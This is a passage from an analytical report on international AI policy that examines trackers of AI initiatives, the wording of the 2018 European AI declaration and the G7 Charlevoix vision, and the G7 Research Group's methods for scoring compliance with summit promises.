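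The redesign gave joint efforts less prominence. The 2022 page was still introduced as an overview of national and international strategies, but none of its three numbered sections was devoted to international ones. The dashboard arranged documents by country of origin, which doesn't suit a declaration made by 25 countries. The Future of Life Institute did put global governance and international cooperation first in its list of policy challenges, which it had cut from 14 to ten. The page therefore explained why governments should cooperate, but it was less useful as a record of where they had done so.

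### Official and civil-society trackers

*AI Policy Resources* (Jones, 2023), a later page from the institute, mainly directed readers to databases run by others. It first listed the OECD's observatory, which dates from February 2020. Governments both inside and outside the OECD supply the observatory's entries, and the OECD relies on official contact points in countries and international organisations to keep them current.

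This gives the observatory better access than an outsider has. A ministry knows about small programmes that never reached the news, including those of local governments. But it chooses what to report, and it has little reason to announce that a programme has lapsed. Jones reported more than 800 initiatives from 69 countries and territories. By March 2025 the total had passed 1,000, still from 69 countries and territories, so most of the growth seems to have come from governments that were already contributing.

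Reporting by country is also awkward for joint texts. The European declaration could appear 25 times if every signatory's contact point entered it. Contact points at international organisations help when an organisation is responsible for a text, but the G7 has no permanent staff to report its texts.

CAIDP, a nonprofit research organisation, fills some of that gap. Its G7 page traces the group's work on AI back to 2016, with extracts from official statements. Readers have to separate these from the centre's own recommendations, which appear on the same page. The centre's annual index, *AI and Democratic Values*, goes beyond listing documents by assessing how countries perform on a set of policy measures. It grades each country separately, so good grades for two governments don't show that either adjusted to the other. To find out whether G7 members kept a particular promise, a reader needs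 the G7 Research Group's scores.

The centre campaigns for the policies it assesses, so its grades reflect a view of what good policy is. In February 2026, for example, it urged the G7's presidency to require human rights assessments and independent oversight of high-risk AI systems. But it can criticise a government more freely than the OECD can, because the OECD depends on its members for money and information. The OECD is more useful for finding out what a government has announced, and a critic such as CAIDP is more useful for finding out what is wrong with it.

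Private trackers can also cover places or subjects that better-known lists neglect. The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) introduced a database meant to show whether AI policy initiatives were gaining ground in the Global South. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) analysed 327 official documents, dated 2015 to 2024, from the African Union, the G20, APEC and ASEAN. It concluded that the usual account of American and Chinese rivalry and European regulation misrepresents international AI policy. A compiler who follows only the United States, China and the European Union would miss most of these documents.

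Other trackers are narrow by design. The IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* (2026), from a professional association for people who work on privacy, covers 29 jurisdictions. The IAPP says that this is a subset and that the tracker does not list every initiative in those jurisdictions.

Two trackers that agree may also have copied from the same source. The Future of Life Institute's dashboard used the OECD's documents. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also used them, along with government websites and news coverage. PwC had built the first version of its tool partly from documents on the institute's website, before the institute adopted the tool to analyse policy. The government's text is therefore better confirmation of an entry than a second tracker.

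### Keeping a list alive

The 2018 resource depended heavily on one member of a charity's staff. By 2022 other people were writing the institute's policy pages, using a different method. Member governments fund the OECD, which can spread the work over dozens of ministries. PwC's software reduced the work of sorting, but somebody still had to collect the documents, check the clusters and publish the results. Yelizarova planned to update the dashboard every quarter.

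The Swiss nonprofit Digital Policy Alert publishes daily updates from official sources, and its software can compare two versions of a rule line by line. The soft-law database at Arizona State University, by contrast, stops in 2019. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI policy* runs through August 2024, as its editors state at the top. A list that is no longer updated is still useful for the years it covers. For someone studying 2018, a database no longer updated after the end of 2019 may be safer than a current one, where later edits can hide what compilers knew at the time.

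Undated pages can mislead readers more easily. The Future of Life Institute's table *Global Governance of AI* described the UN's scientific panel on AI as forthcoming. A development copy with that wording is still online, although the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, according to *International Organisations and AI*, a page from RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator. The institute announced a revamped version of its global governance pages in a mid-2026 newsletter, *What does global governance of AI look like?*, but a search engine can still lead readers to the old copy.

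### Rating initiatives by what they do

The same table replaced the map of 2018 with a more demanding question: which jobs does each initiative do? The Future of Life Institute took seven "building blocks" from studies of how governments had managed other technologies:

1. Red lines, meaning practices that all countries prohibit.
2. Safety standards.
3. Technical cooperation, such as joint research.
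4. Emergency response.
5. Sharing the benefits of AI.
6. Compliance mechanisms, which check whether countries keep an agreement and enforce it.
7. Institutions to run the system.

For each initiative, the institute marked a block as nonexistent, insufficient or sufficient, and gave its reasons for the last two. It found no initiative that covered emergency response or compliance.

A reader learns more from this than from a total, because six initiatives that all promise joint research leave the same gaps as one. The weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as sufficient, and the Future of Life Institute has strong views on that. It campaigns for binding international rules on AI, and its earlier AI Governance Scorecard compared other people's proposals while putting forward a safety framework of its own. Because the institute publishes its reasons, a reader who would set a lower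 bar can disagree with a rating and still use the table.

The method also works on the efforts of 2018. The European declaration would go under technical cooperation, because its signatories promised to work together on research. The weapons talks concerned a possible red line, but the cell would be marked "nonexistent" until states agreed to one. The G7 leaders' promise at Charlevoix to promote "human-centric" AI and foster public trust is harder to place. It might count as a first step towards safety standards or as no step at all, depending on what it committed them to do.

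## Reading what a declaration commits its signatories to

A government can break a promise to publish a report by June, but it can hardly break a promise to "foster public trust". To tell which kind of promise a joint text contains, a reader can ask six questions about each one:

1. **Who is to act?** If the text names a government or a ministry, others know whom to ask for results.
2. **What act would count as doing it?** It should be something a government can show, such as a law, a grant or a published report.
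3. **By when?** Without a date, a government that has done nothing can say that it is still working on it.
4. **With what money?** Research and training need a budget, and a text that omits one leaves each government free to spend nothing.
5. **Who checks?** An outsider or a named office is more likely to report a failure than the governments that failed.
6. **What follows from failure?** The cost may be a fine, a lost benefit or just an embarrassing report.

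The last two matter most where a government gains by cheating, as it might in a race to develop AI.

Five G7 countries and the EU adopted the Government of Canada's *Ocean Plastics Charter* at Charlevoix on the same day as the AI text, and it makes a good first exercise. The signatories promised to recycle and reuse at least 55 per cent of plastic packaging by 2030, "working with industry and other levels of government". The act and the date are clear, but the signatories share the job with companies and local authorities, so a government that misses the target can blame them. The charter sets no budget for the work and no penalty for failure, and Canada only invites its partners to report through their own procedures. Two of the six questions therefore have clear answers, more than for most promises in the AI texts of 2018.

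Scholars of international law have a more formal version of the test. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) rated international arrangements on obligation (whether the rules legally bind states), precision (whether they define the required conduct clearly) and delegation (whether a third party may interpret them and settle disputes). These can vary separately, so a declaration doesn't have to be vague. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War text on European security, was fairly precise although its signatories had made clear that it did not legally bind them. The paper rated the G7 low on all three.

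Dates, money and monitoring also appear in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto uses. The manual calls such details "compliance catalysts" because they guide governments in carrying out a promise.

### The European declaration

Twenty-four EU members and Norway signed *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* in Brussels on 10 April 2018. It looks rather like a treaty, with the states' formal names at the top and a note at the end that there is one original, in English. But it has no provision for ratification, and its wording is mostly general. Abbott and colleagues cite a US State Department manual, according to which vague undertakings with no criteria for performance are often a sign that the parties don't intend to be legally bound.

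The signatories agreed to cooperate in the broad areas of industrial capacity, social and economic change, and the legal and ethical framework, and they listed 14 actions. Five of these require only talk. Governments were to exchange views on research agendas, on ethical and legal frameworks, and on AI's effects on jobs; exchange best practices on using AI in government; and keep up a dialogue with the European Commission. A government could do all five without changing any policy, so even perfect compliance with them would not amount to coordination.

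The signatories made only one commitment about their own spending on AI, which was to "consider" giving AI research funding priority. A government that considered this and decided against it would still have honoured the agreement. The list of signatures also suggests that nobody expected new money, since no finance minister signed. The signatories included Malta's education minister, Sweden's minister for housing and digital development, and the deputy permanent representatives of Italy and Austria to the EU.

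The other eight actions commit governments to more, but seldom specify how much. In four, governments agreed to "contribute" to a network of Digital Innovation Hubs, to making AI available to public bodies and companies, to opening up public data, and to making AI systems trustworthy. The commitments on hubs and data are the easiest to check because hubs and datasets can be counted, but there is no minimum, so a single dataset would be enough. Governments also agreed to cooperate on strengthening research centres, to support a "European AI Alliance" of interested groups, and to work towards a common European approach, modernising national policies "where needed", which each government would presumably decide for itself.

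The remaining action has the strongest verb, "ensure", and one of the least definite aims. Governments agreed to ensure that humans remain at the centre of AI development and to prevent harmful uses. No government could achieve this through a single act or guarantee the result.

After the list, the signatories committed to "a regular assessment" of progress. They did not specify who would write it, how often, or whether it would be public. Either a meeting every spring or a confidential note every five years would satisfy the clause. A declaration on sharing genetic data, signed on the same day and reproduced in *EU Genomic Datasharing* (2019), was slightly more specific because it invited the Commission to report regularly.

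### The Charlevoix vision

In the G7's *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the leaders use one opening phrase, "commit to", for all 12 points. Much of what they committed to depends on other people. They promised to encourage industry to invest in AI that supports growth and women's economic empowerment, to promote the use of AI by small companies, to encourage voluntary codes on digital security, and to facilitate discussion among interested groups. A minister could claim to have encouraged investment just by giving a speech in favour of it.

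Governments themselves would have to act on other points, such as retraining workers, exchanging information about training in AI skills, and involving women and underrepresented groups in AI projects. The promise to "provide guidance on human intervention in AI decision-making processes" is perhaps the easiest to check, because readers can look for guidance published by a ministry. But the leaders did not say which decisions the guidance should cover or when it should appear.

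The eleventh point, to ensure that AI respects "applicable frameworks" for privacy, is firmly worded but refers to rules that governments already had. The GDPR had taken effect in the G7's four EU countries two weeks earlier, so these countries promised little beyond what their own law required. The twelfth point is unusually specific about trade, naming forced technology transfer, unjustified rules on where companies must store data, and compulsory disclosure of source code. The leaders agreed to address these practices but did not say how.

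| | European declaration | Charlevoix vision |
|---|---|---|
| **Opening verbs** | 14 actions: contribute (4), exchange views (3), exchange best practices, work towards, encourage, consider, cooperate, ensure, engage (1 each) | 12 points: support (4), promote (3), encourage (2), endeavour, facilitate, ensure (1 each) |
| **Who is to act?** | Signatory governments; no ministry named | G7 governments, often by encouraging companies |
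| **What act would count?** | Talks, for five actions; mostly undefined for the rest | Mostly undefined; published guidance is the clearest case |
| **By when?** | No date | No date |
| **With what money?** | No sum; governments "consider" research funding | No sum; general references to investment |
| **Who checks?** | The signatories, in a "regular assessment" | Nobody named |
| **What follows from failure?** | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

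The table counts only the first verb of each item, but several items contain more than one promise. The Global Governance Program's manual would often split these, because it generally treats different actions as separate commitments even when they share a goal. The 12 Charlevoix points could therefore yield more than 12 commitments, and two totals are comparable only if they count the same thing.

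### How much the verbs matter

There is some evidence that governments are more likely to keep commitments that use strong verbs. According to the manual, John Kirton and Jessica Rapson compared possible causes of compliance with more than 200 G20 commitments and found that the strength of the verb was the best predictor. But some climate commitments were exceptions. G20 members' average compliance was 13 per cent for one that began "We are committed to support" and 95 per cent for another in which they agreed merely to help overcome market barriers.

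The manual's figures for the G7's 2025 summit greatly exaggerate the difference in compliance between ambitious and less ambitious commitments. It lists average compliance of 78 per cent for 12 ambitious commitments, identified mainly by their verbs, and 35 per cent for 8 less ambitious ones, but Kirton had halved the second group's scores as a penalty for low ambition. The average for all 20 was 75 per cent before the penalty, so the less ambitious group must have averaged about 70 per cent, and the real gap was about 8 points.

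It isn't always obvious which verb to count. The manual lists "committed to support" as strong and "support" alone as weak. If a coder counts the leaders' opening "commit to", all 12 Charlevoix points are strong. If the coder counts only the points' own verbs, the four that begin with "support" are weak. Even a strong verb may require little. Signatories can meet the manual's definition of "promote", for instance, by renewing an old effort.

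Forceful wording does not make a text binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 94 "must" requirements in the documents it examined, most of them outside binding law.

### Rewriting a promise so that it can be checked

One of the European actions reads: "Cooperate on reinforcing AI research centres and supporting their pan-European dimension." A version that answers all six questions might look like this, with invented sums and dates:

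> Each signatory's research ministry will spend at least €5 million a year from 2019 to 2021, on top of its 2018 AI budget, on projects shared by AI research centres in two or more signatory countries. It will send its accounts to the European Commission by 31 March of the following year, and the Commission will publish them within three months. A signatory that falls short will add the missing sum to its spending the next year.

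The phrase "on top of its 2018 AI budget" prevents a ministry from counting an old programme under a new label. A share of each country's research spending would be fairer than a flat €5 million, which is trivial for Germany and a lot for Malta. The accounts would show only that the money was spent, not whether the research was any good.

Finance ministries would have had to approve this version, and some would surely have refused. The signatories could instead have made a cheaper promise that was still easy to check, such as to publish, by 31 December 2018, a list of the joint AI projects each was funding. This would have cost almost nothing, and anyone could have checked on 1 January 2019 which signatories had not done it.

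### When the answers mislead

A vague text can lead to more definite rules later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on protecting the ozone layer was mostly general language, and a reader who applied the six questions to it would have expected little. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise rules. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a closer parallel to the AI texts because, unlike the convention, it was not a binding treaty. As Abbott and colleagues describe it, the declaration was aspirational and not very precise, but governments later wrote binding duties into the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

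In HIIG's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way* (2018), Christian Djeffal, a researcher at a Berlin institute for internet research, compared the European declaration to the European Coal and Steel Community, from which the European Union grew. Djeffal suggested that cooperation on technology might similarly spread to economic and then social policy, and hoped that it would. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the coal and steel countries set up an authority with powers of its own, while the AI signatories set up nothing. Djeffal acknowledged that merely exchanging views on ethics and law left each country some leeway.

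More definite European measures did follow. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) traces a path from the declaration through the Coordinated Plan to the AI Act. But the order of events doesn't show that the declaration caused them. According to its preamble, EU leaders had asked the Commission in October 2017 for a European approach to AI, and the Commission had already announced a policy paper for April 2018. It is also easy to overrate vague texts by remembering only the few that were followed by concrete measures.

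A precise commitment can also mislead, because it may not require any change in behaviour. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles an hour. A speed limit of 55 would not slow them down, but a "drive slowly" sign may bring them down to 40 if they take it to mean 10 miles an hour slower than usual. Similarly, a government that has already budgeted €50 million for AI research can do well on the test without changing its plans if it promises to spend that amount by next December, names the ministry responsible and invites auditors.

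To tell whether a promise is new, a reader has to compare it with the laws and budgets that existed before the government signed. In *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, Juricevic made this comparison part of a system for scoring summit promises, checking whether each one changed the status quo or continued an existing initiative.

A deadline is useful even if governments miss it, because it lets people judge whether the work is late. In the genetic data declaration, the signatories agreed to work towards making at least a million sequenced genomes accessible in the EU by 2022. According to the European Commission's *European '1+ Million Genomes' initiative*, the project to build the necessary data network began only in November 2022, and a plan endorsed a year later runs to 2027. The work took longer than the signatories had hoped. The AI declaration had no schedule, so nobody could say whether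 it was on time.

### The dispute over soft law

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defended soft law as a practical necessity. AI cuts across industries and government agencies' remits, which makes it hard to regulate as a whole. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant (2019) argued that soft law is quick to adopt and revise, and that it lets organisations try several approaches at once and apply them across borders. He still called it a second-best solution.

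The European declaration gained signatories quickly. The European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) records that Romania, Greece, Cyprus and Croatia had joined by July, so every EU member had signed within four months. Treaties can take far longer. Golpayegani and colleagues note that no signatory had ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention by March 2026, 18 months after it opened for signature.

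Defenders also argue that governments which distrust one another will sign a non-binding text when they would refuse a binding one. Such governments also seem willing to sign vague texts when they would refuse precise ones, even when neither is binding. The whole G7 adopted the Charlevoix vision, but the United States and Japan declined to sign the plastics charter, which had targets and dates, according to *G7*, a summit report by the German broadcaster DW. On 10 April 2018, 25 countries signed the AI declaration, while the European Commission's *EU countries will cooperate in linking genomic databases across borders* (2018) reports only 13 signatories for the genetic data text. France and Germany signed the first but not the second. The texts also differed in subject, and governments may have had other reasons not to sign.

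In *Hard vs. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack (2010) describe two critics who object to soft law in principle. Jan Klabbers held that a rule is either binding or not, and that soft law can hide the use of administrative power from citizens. Prosper Weil feared that rules with different degrees of force would destabilise international law as a whole.

The more practical complaint is that soft law takes the place of rules, and Marchant's own examples give it some support. In April 2018 the European Commission proposed no new AI regulation, although many members of the European Parliament had asked for it. In the same month a House of Lords report recommended a voluntary code for Britain and called general AI legislation inappropriate at that stage. Marchant also conceded that responsible organisations follow such codes while others ignore them, and that a code can make it look as if someone is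 addressing a problem when nobody is.

Defenders can reply that a voluntary code may prepare the way for a law, as the Lords said of their proposed code. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, but the Act did not enter into force until August 2024, more than six years after the declaration. Golpayegani and colleagues describe it as a response to the limited practical effect of earlier non-binding texts. Soft law therefore did not prevent regulation in Europe, though critics can fairly say that it was a poor substitute while companies waited for binding rules.

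Marchant suggested that insurers could enforce a code by refusing to cover companies that ignore it, research funders by withholding grants, and journals by rejecting papers. This is plausible for companies and laboratories, but it helps much less with the declarations of 2018, because governments don't need an insurer's approval to run an AI policy. Pressure on a government has to come from voters, parliaments and other governments, who need to know what was promised.

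*Aiming for AI Interoperability* points out that soft law on AI developed faster and is more plentiful than binding law, but that the many efforts overlap and compete. Marchant proposed a committee to coordinate them. Critics would prefer binding rules, but many places still have none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds only one binding text among the international instruments it lists.

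Shaffer and Pollack offer a way to predict which side will be right in a given case. When powerful states agree, they tend to use soft law to build on binding rules or prepare for them. When they disagree, some of them promote soft law to weaken binding rules they dislike. Their example is the long dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. The Charlevoix text leaves room for a similar dispute over data, because governments can cite its eleventh point in favor of strict privacy rules and its twelfth in favor of letting information flow freely across borders, and the leaders signed up to both without deciding which should prevail.

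## Scoring whether G7 promises were kept

Since 1996, volunteers in the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto have checked every year whether G7 members do what their leaders promise, and politicians quote their results. At the 2015 summit, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, cited the group's figure of about 80 per cent compliance and added that Germany, at 87 per cent, had done pretty well.

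### From communiqué to score

The group's analysts begin by identifying the commitments in the summit documents. Under the Global Governance Program's manual, a sentence counts as a commitment if the leaders jointly promise to take some future action themselves, in terms specific enough to measure. "We will" and "we pledge" normally qualify, but "we welcome" does not. A promise to continue doing something also counts, on the reasoning that the leaders might otherwise stop.

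They then split sentences that contain several promises into separate commitments. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) lists the 23 commitments this produced from the 12 points of the Charlevoix vision. The first point produced five, on privacy rules, cybersecurity, telling people about existing law, industry research on safety, and other technologies that protect privacy. The promise to involve more people in AI became three, for women, underrepresented populations and marginalised individuals, although one government programme could easily serve all three groups.

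A summit may produce hundreds of commitments, so the G7 Research Group assesses a sample. Its *Reference Manual for Summit Commitment and Compliance Coding* (2016), the edition closest in date to Charlevoix, recommends choosing important commitments from every summit document, roughly in proportion to how many each contains. The secondary criteria include whether governments can comply within a year, whether reliable information is available, and whether scoring guidelines exist or would be easy to write. These secondary criteria save the volunteers a lot of work, but they also bias the sample towards promises that are quick to keep and easy to research.

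For each commitment in the sample, the analysts define the main words and write a rule for the three possible scores: +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. They then search government websites, official documents and news reports for actions each member took between one summit and the next. A minister's speech is the weakest evidence, and a new budget, programme or law is stronger. Action by a province or state counts too.

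If a thorough search finds nothing, the member gets −1. A government that publishes little may therefore score worse than one that did no more but issued press releases. The group accepts that gaps in the evidence probably lower the scores, and it invites corrections.

### What the percentage means

The group converts an average score into a percentage with the formula (score + 1) / 2. If all eight members (the seven countries and the European Union) comply partially, their average is 0, which converts to 50 per cent. Four full scores and four failures also give 50 per cent. In the first case no government fully kept its promise, though a reader who sees "50 per cent" may think that half the promises were kept.

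Merkel's 80 per cent corresponds to an average score of +0.6. That average could come from 80 per cent full compliance and 20 per cent failure, or from 60 per cent full and 40 per cent partial compliance, so the share of full compliance must lie between 60 and 80 per cent.

The *2018 G7 Charlevoix Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Hou, Tops and Ou, 2019) gave a headline compliance figure of 76 per cent for the first six months after the summit. Its table contains 156 individual scores, of which 94 are for full compliance, 48 for partial compliance and 14 for failure, so members had fully complied in 60 per cent of cases.

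### The missing AI promises of 2018

The group counted 315 commitments at Charlevoix and assessed 20. It had numbered the AI commitments within three weeks of the summit, since Warren (2018), *T7 Recommendations Realized in the 2018 G7 Charlevoix Commitments*, refers to several of them by number. Their numbers run from 140 to 162, and none of the 20 falls in that range. These were the first AI commitments G7 leaders had made, so a reader might suspect the group of avoiding promises too vague to score.

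The omission of the AI commitments is poor evidence of anything by itself, because chance could have produced it. If the group had drawn its sample at random, the first draw would have had a 292/315 chance of missing the AI commitments, the second a 291/314 chance, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives 0.21, so about one random sample in five would have contained no AI commitment.

But the group doesn't choose commitments at random. The AI vision was a separate summit document containing 7 per cent of the commitments, so under the 2016 manual one or two of the 20 should have come from it. Seven of the 20 were on climate and the environment, and four were on gender equality. The manual lists many other criteria, and no sample of 20 could satisfy them all. AI was also a new subject for the summit, with no earlier scoring guidelines to reuse, which may have made the group less likely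 to choose it.

The *2018 G7 Charlevoix Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hou, Tops and Ou, 2019) tracked the 20 selected commitments until 25 July 2019, but none of them was about AI. The 2018 scores therefore don't show whether the G7 kept its promises on AI.

The group later returned to the AI text. Kirton's list of December 2025 gives a score of 75 per cent for one of the 23 commitments, a promise to promote retraining programmes for people at risk of being left out of new jobs. It also records that an analyst was assigned the neighbouring commitment in January 2025. The only score for 2018 is therefore for job training, which governments were likely to be paying for with or without AI.

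The scores also seem to depend heavily on the scoring rule. In the communiqué of the same summit, the leaders resolved to ensure that all workers had the skills and education to adapt to new technology, and by December 2018 all eight members had full marks for that promise. The AI text contained a similar retraining promise that also mentioned policies aimed at women and underrepresented groups, and it scored 25 points lower.

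### A perfect score in 2019

At Biarritz in August 2019, the leaders made one commitment on AI. They promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", to understand and regularly share research results and best practices, and to bring together international AI initiatives. The *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020) gave all eight members full marks.

For scoring, the group divided the promise into four parts:

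1. exploring ways to understand AI better;
2. exploring ways to share results;
3. exploring ways to share best practices;
4. supporting the development of international best practices.

A member scored +1 for acting on three parts of a promise, 0 for two, and −1 for one or none. "Exploring ways" could mean setting up a working group, joining a research programme or providing some money. Because any three parts were enough, a government could score +1 without acting on the fourth, which came closest to coordination.

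Much of the evidence is thin. Canada's entry includes a public podcast about how federal regulators could use AI, a list of companies able to sell AI to the government, and a CA$492 million grant for science and engineering in general, including AI. France's entry mentions that a junior minister raised AI among other regulatory problems at a G20 meeting in Japan.

The same entry includes a much more substantial step, a joint working group that France and Germany set up in October 2019 to seek coordinated action on AI standards and a common position on AI legislation. If the group succeeded, each government would have adjusted its policy to the other's. The scoring rule treated the working group and the podcast alike, because it required only that a member had done something under each heading.

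The first item of evidence for both Canada and France, the announcement of the Global Partnership on AI on 26 August 2019, also came one day too early. The scoring period began on 27 August, the day after the summit. The group's rules generally exclude earlier action, except for promises that a member has already fully carried out and does not reverse, and multi-year budgets announced shortly before a summit. The announcement fits neither exception very well.

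Removing it would probably not change either score. In September, Canada and Quebec promised money for a research centre in Montreal. France hosted a forum on AI in October, and the partnership formally began work in June 2020. The early date is a bigger problem for crediting the partnership to the Biarritz promise, because both came out of the same meeting.

### Why vague promises score well

A broad promise gives analysts more actions to count. As a hypothetical example, suppose a government takes 20 actions on AI in a year and must meet three of a promise's four parts to get full marks. If the parts are so broad that each action has a 15 per cent chance of fitting any one of them, there is a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.85²⁰) that at least one action fits a given part. The government would then get full marks about 99 per cent of the time.

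If the parts are narrow, and each action has only a 1 per cent chance of fitting a given part, the chance of meeting that part falls to 18 per cent and the chance of full marks to about 2 per cent. Both calculations assume that the matches are independent. The government has done the same things in each case, so the drop comes entirely from the wording of the promise.

*2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scored promises made at the 2025 summit in Canada. It found that every member fully complied with a promise of "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature", and with promises to promote investment in quantum technology, improve border management and keep working on infrastructure with poorer countries. The lowest score, 31 per cent, went to a promise to draw up a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with minimum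 criteria for the market. No member fully complied with that promise, which is easy to check because a roadmap either exists or does not.

Still, a vague promise can score badly. The Charlevoix leaders said they would "explore" broader insurance against disasters, the same verb as in the 2019 AI promise, and by December 2018 this had the lowest score of all 20 commitments, at 38 per cent. Perhaps the scoring rule was stricter, but governments were also constantly announcing AI programmes and probably did much less about disaster insurance. Vague wording helps a promise's score most in fields where governments are already active.

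Studies of past scores don't settle whether firm promises score higher than vague ones. In the Global Governance Program's manual, Kirton reports that members averaged 78 per cent on 12 commitments with strong verbs from the 1996 Lyon summit and 60 per cent on nine with weak ones. But a promise with a strong verb, such as "promote", can still be vague.

Deadlines are a better measure of precision. Pirzada, a researcher in the group, reports 76 per cent compliance with climate commitments that had deadlines. That is close to the G7's average of 78 per cent for all subjects, but a fair comparison would be with climate commitments that had none. The G8 Research Group's *G7/8 Summit Compliance Data Sets by Issue, 1985-2013* (2015) covers 425 scored commitments and would allow a more thorough test. Someone could rate each commitment for precision without seeing its score, then compare the ratings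 with the scores.

One remedy is to give demanding promises more weight. In a study of debt and trade promises made from 1996 to 1999, Juricevic ranked commitments by ambition and significance before scoring compliance. The version on the G7 Research Group's website gives a point for a promise that answers a current crisis or helps prevent a future one, and up to two more for a promise that reaches beyond the G8's own countries. Kirton's cruder method halves scores for promises with weak verbs. His list of weak verbs includes "continue", so the perfect score for AI in 2019 would become 50 per cent. Either method is more informative than the raw average, but somebody still has to judge which promises are demanding.

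### Whether the summit caused the action

In 2016 the group did not count compliance that happened by chance. By 2026 such compliance could count, because the group's manual did not require "strict causality". The change is understandable, since volunteers working from public documents can seldom find out why a cabinet approved a programme. But under the later rule, a score of +1 means only that a government acted consistently with its promise, which it might have done without the summit.

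Canada's record for 2019 includes ten research teams it funded with Britain in February 2020, under an initiative the two countries had launched in June 2019, two months before the Biarritz summit. Germany had also proposed joint AI research with France in July 2018, so the plans the two governments agreed in October 2019 had begun before the promise they were supposed to fulfil.

Another check is to look at countries that never made the promise. South Korea, Singapore, Mexico and New Zealand helped launch the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, although none had signed up to the Biarritz text. If the group had scored them, each could have cited the partnership as evidence of compliance. The G7 may have influenced these four in other ways, but they weren't keeping a promise of their own.

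Leaders also have some choice over what they promise. Their officials spend a lot of time negotiating the text, and the Global Governance Program takes this as confirmation that the leaders intend to comply. But each government could equally be using the negotiations to remove whatever it doesn't plan to do. If so, high scores would reflect careful drafting, and the summit might have changed very little.

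Kirton is more optimistic, concluding from the AI scores that what G7 leaders promise at their summits, "their governments then do back home". Governments did mostly do what they had promised in the cases the group assessed. But this doesn't show that they acted because of the promises, and the manual Kirton helped write warns against assuming so without detailed process-tracing, which means following a decision step by step through records and interviews.

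Someone who wanted to test a Charlevoix promise could do better than the group's usual method without much more work. Take the promise to provide guidance on human intervention in AI decisions. The rule, written before looking at any evidence, might be:

- **+1** if a ministry published guidance on when a person must review an AI system's decision, and began work on it after 9 June 2018;
- **0** if it published only a draft, or had begun the work before the summit;
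- **−1** if it published nothing.

The same researcher should then apply the rule to a few comparable countries outside the G7. If they did as well as the members, the summit probably had little effect. If the members did clearly better, and their officials referred to Charlevoix when they started the work, there would be a reasonable case that the summit had an effect. Scores under this rule would be lower than the group's, because work already under way would not earn full marks.

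### AI promises and scores up to 2026

After Charlevoix, the leaders made almost no commitments on AI for four years. The table gives Kirton's counts and scores up to 2024, and final scores from van Nieuwstadt and Goheen for 2025.

| Summit | AI commitments | Scored | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2018, Charlevoix** | 23 | 1 | 75% |
| **2019, Biarritz** | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| **2020, held online** | 0 | – | – |
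| **2021, Cornwall** | 1 | 1 | 94% |
| **2022, Elmau** | 0 | – | – |
| **2023, Hiroshima** | 6 | 1 | 100% |
| **2024, Apulia** | 25 | None listed | – |
| **2025, Kananaskis** | About 48 | 2 that mention AI | 88% each |

The counts of AI commitments are inexact. For 2018, Kirton's text gives 24, but his list contains 23. *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, Scott's article for the 2026 summit, also gives 23. For 2024, Kirton lists 25 AI commitments, while Scott puts AI at over 85 per cent of 33 technology commitments, which would be at least 29. For 2025, Kirton counts 47 in the leaders' AI statement but lists 48, and he adds one from the chair's summary. His larger figure of 70 for that year includes quantum technology.

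Kirton's average of 92 per cent for AI is calculated correctly, but it rests on one score from each of four summits, at which leaders made a total of 31 AI commitments. Adding the two scores from 2025 lowers it to about 91 per cent. The promises behind the average also differ greatly. In 2021 the leaders said they would "aim to rally all partners" around their approach to AI. In 2023 they told ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI process, for discussions on generative AI (systems that produce text or images), by the end of the year. Scott dates its launch to October, so anyone can check that the ministers met the deadline. The perfect score for 2023 therefore means more than the one for 2019, even though a working group for discussions was a modest promise.

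Scott's averages for digital topics as a whole are inconsistent. Scott gives an overall average of 74 per cent for 22 assessed commitments, with 72 per cent in 2019 as the lowest year. The other yearly averages given are 75 per cent for 2018, 94 for 2024, 97 for 2023 and 100 for 2000. Even if each of those four years had only one assessed commitment and the other 18 all came from 2019, the overall average would be 75.5 per cent. The true figure should be higher, because the group assessed only three digital commitments in 2019.

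The members' averages also cast doubt on the overall figure. They range from 51 per cent for Italy to 90 per cent for the United Kingdom, with a mean of 77 per cent. Russia belonged to the group until 2014, and low Russian scores might explain why the overall figure is below that mean, but they would not explain why it is so close to the score for the worst year. Citing individual years is safer because readers can check them.

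The 2025 figure does pass such a check. Scott reports an average of 83 per cent for six digital commitments by December 2025, and the interim scores in van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's table also average 83 per cent. By June 2026 the average had risen to 91 per cent, mainly because the score for data security rose from 63 to 88 per cent and the score for AI for small companies rose from 75 to 88.

Digital promises thus scored higher than the 2025 sample as a whole, which had a final score of 80 per cent. The G7 Research Group gave each of the previous five summits a final score between 90 and 96 per cent. The group picks a new sample of promises each year, so the decline may reflect worse compliance or a harder set of promises.

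The G7 leaders met again at Evian, France, in June 2026. Kirton (2026) judged the summit favourably six weeks later in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, when governments had had little time to act on their promises. Final compliance scores for Evian are due shortly before the 2027 summit.

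## Following the European declaration to its results

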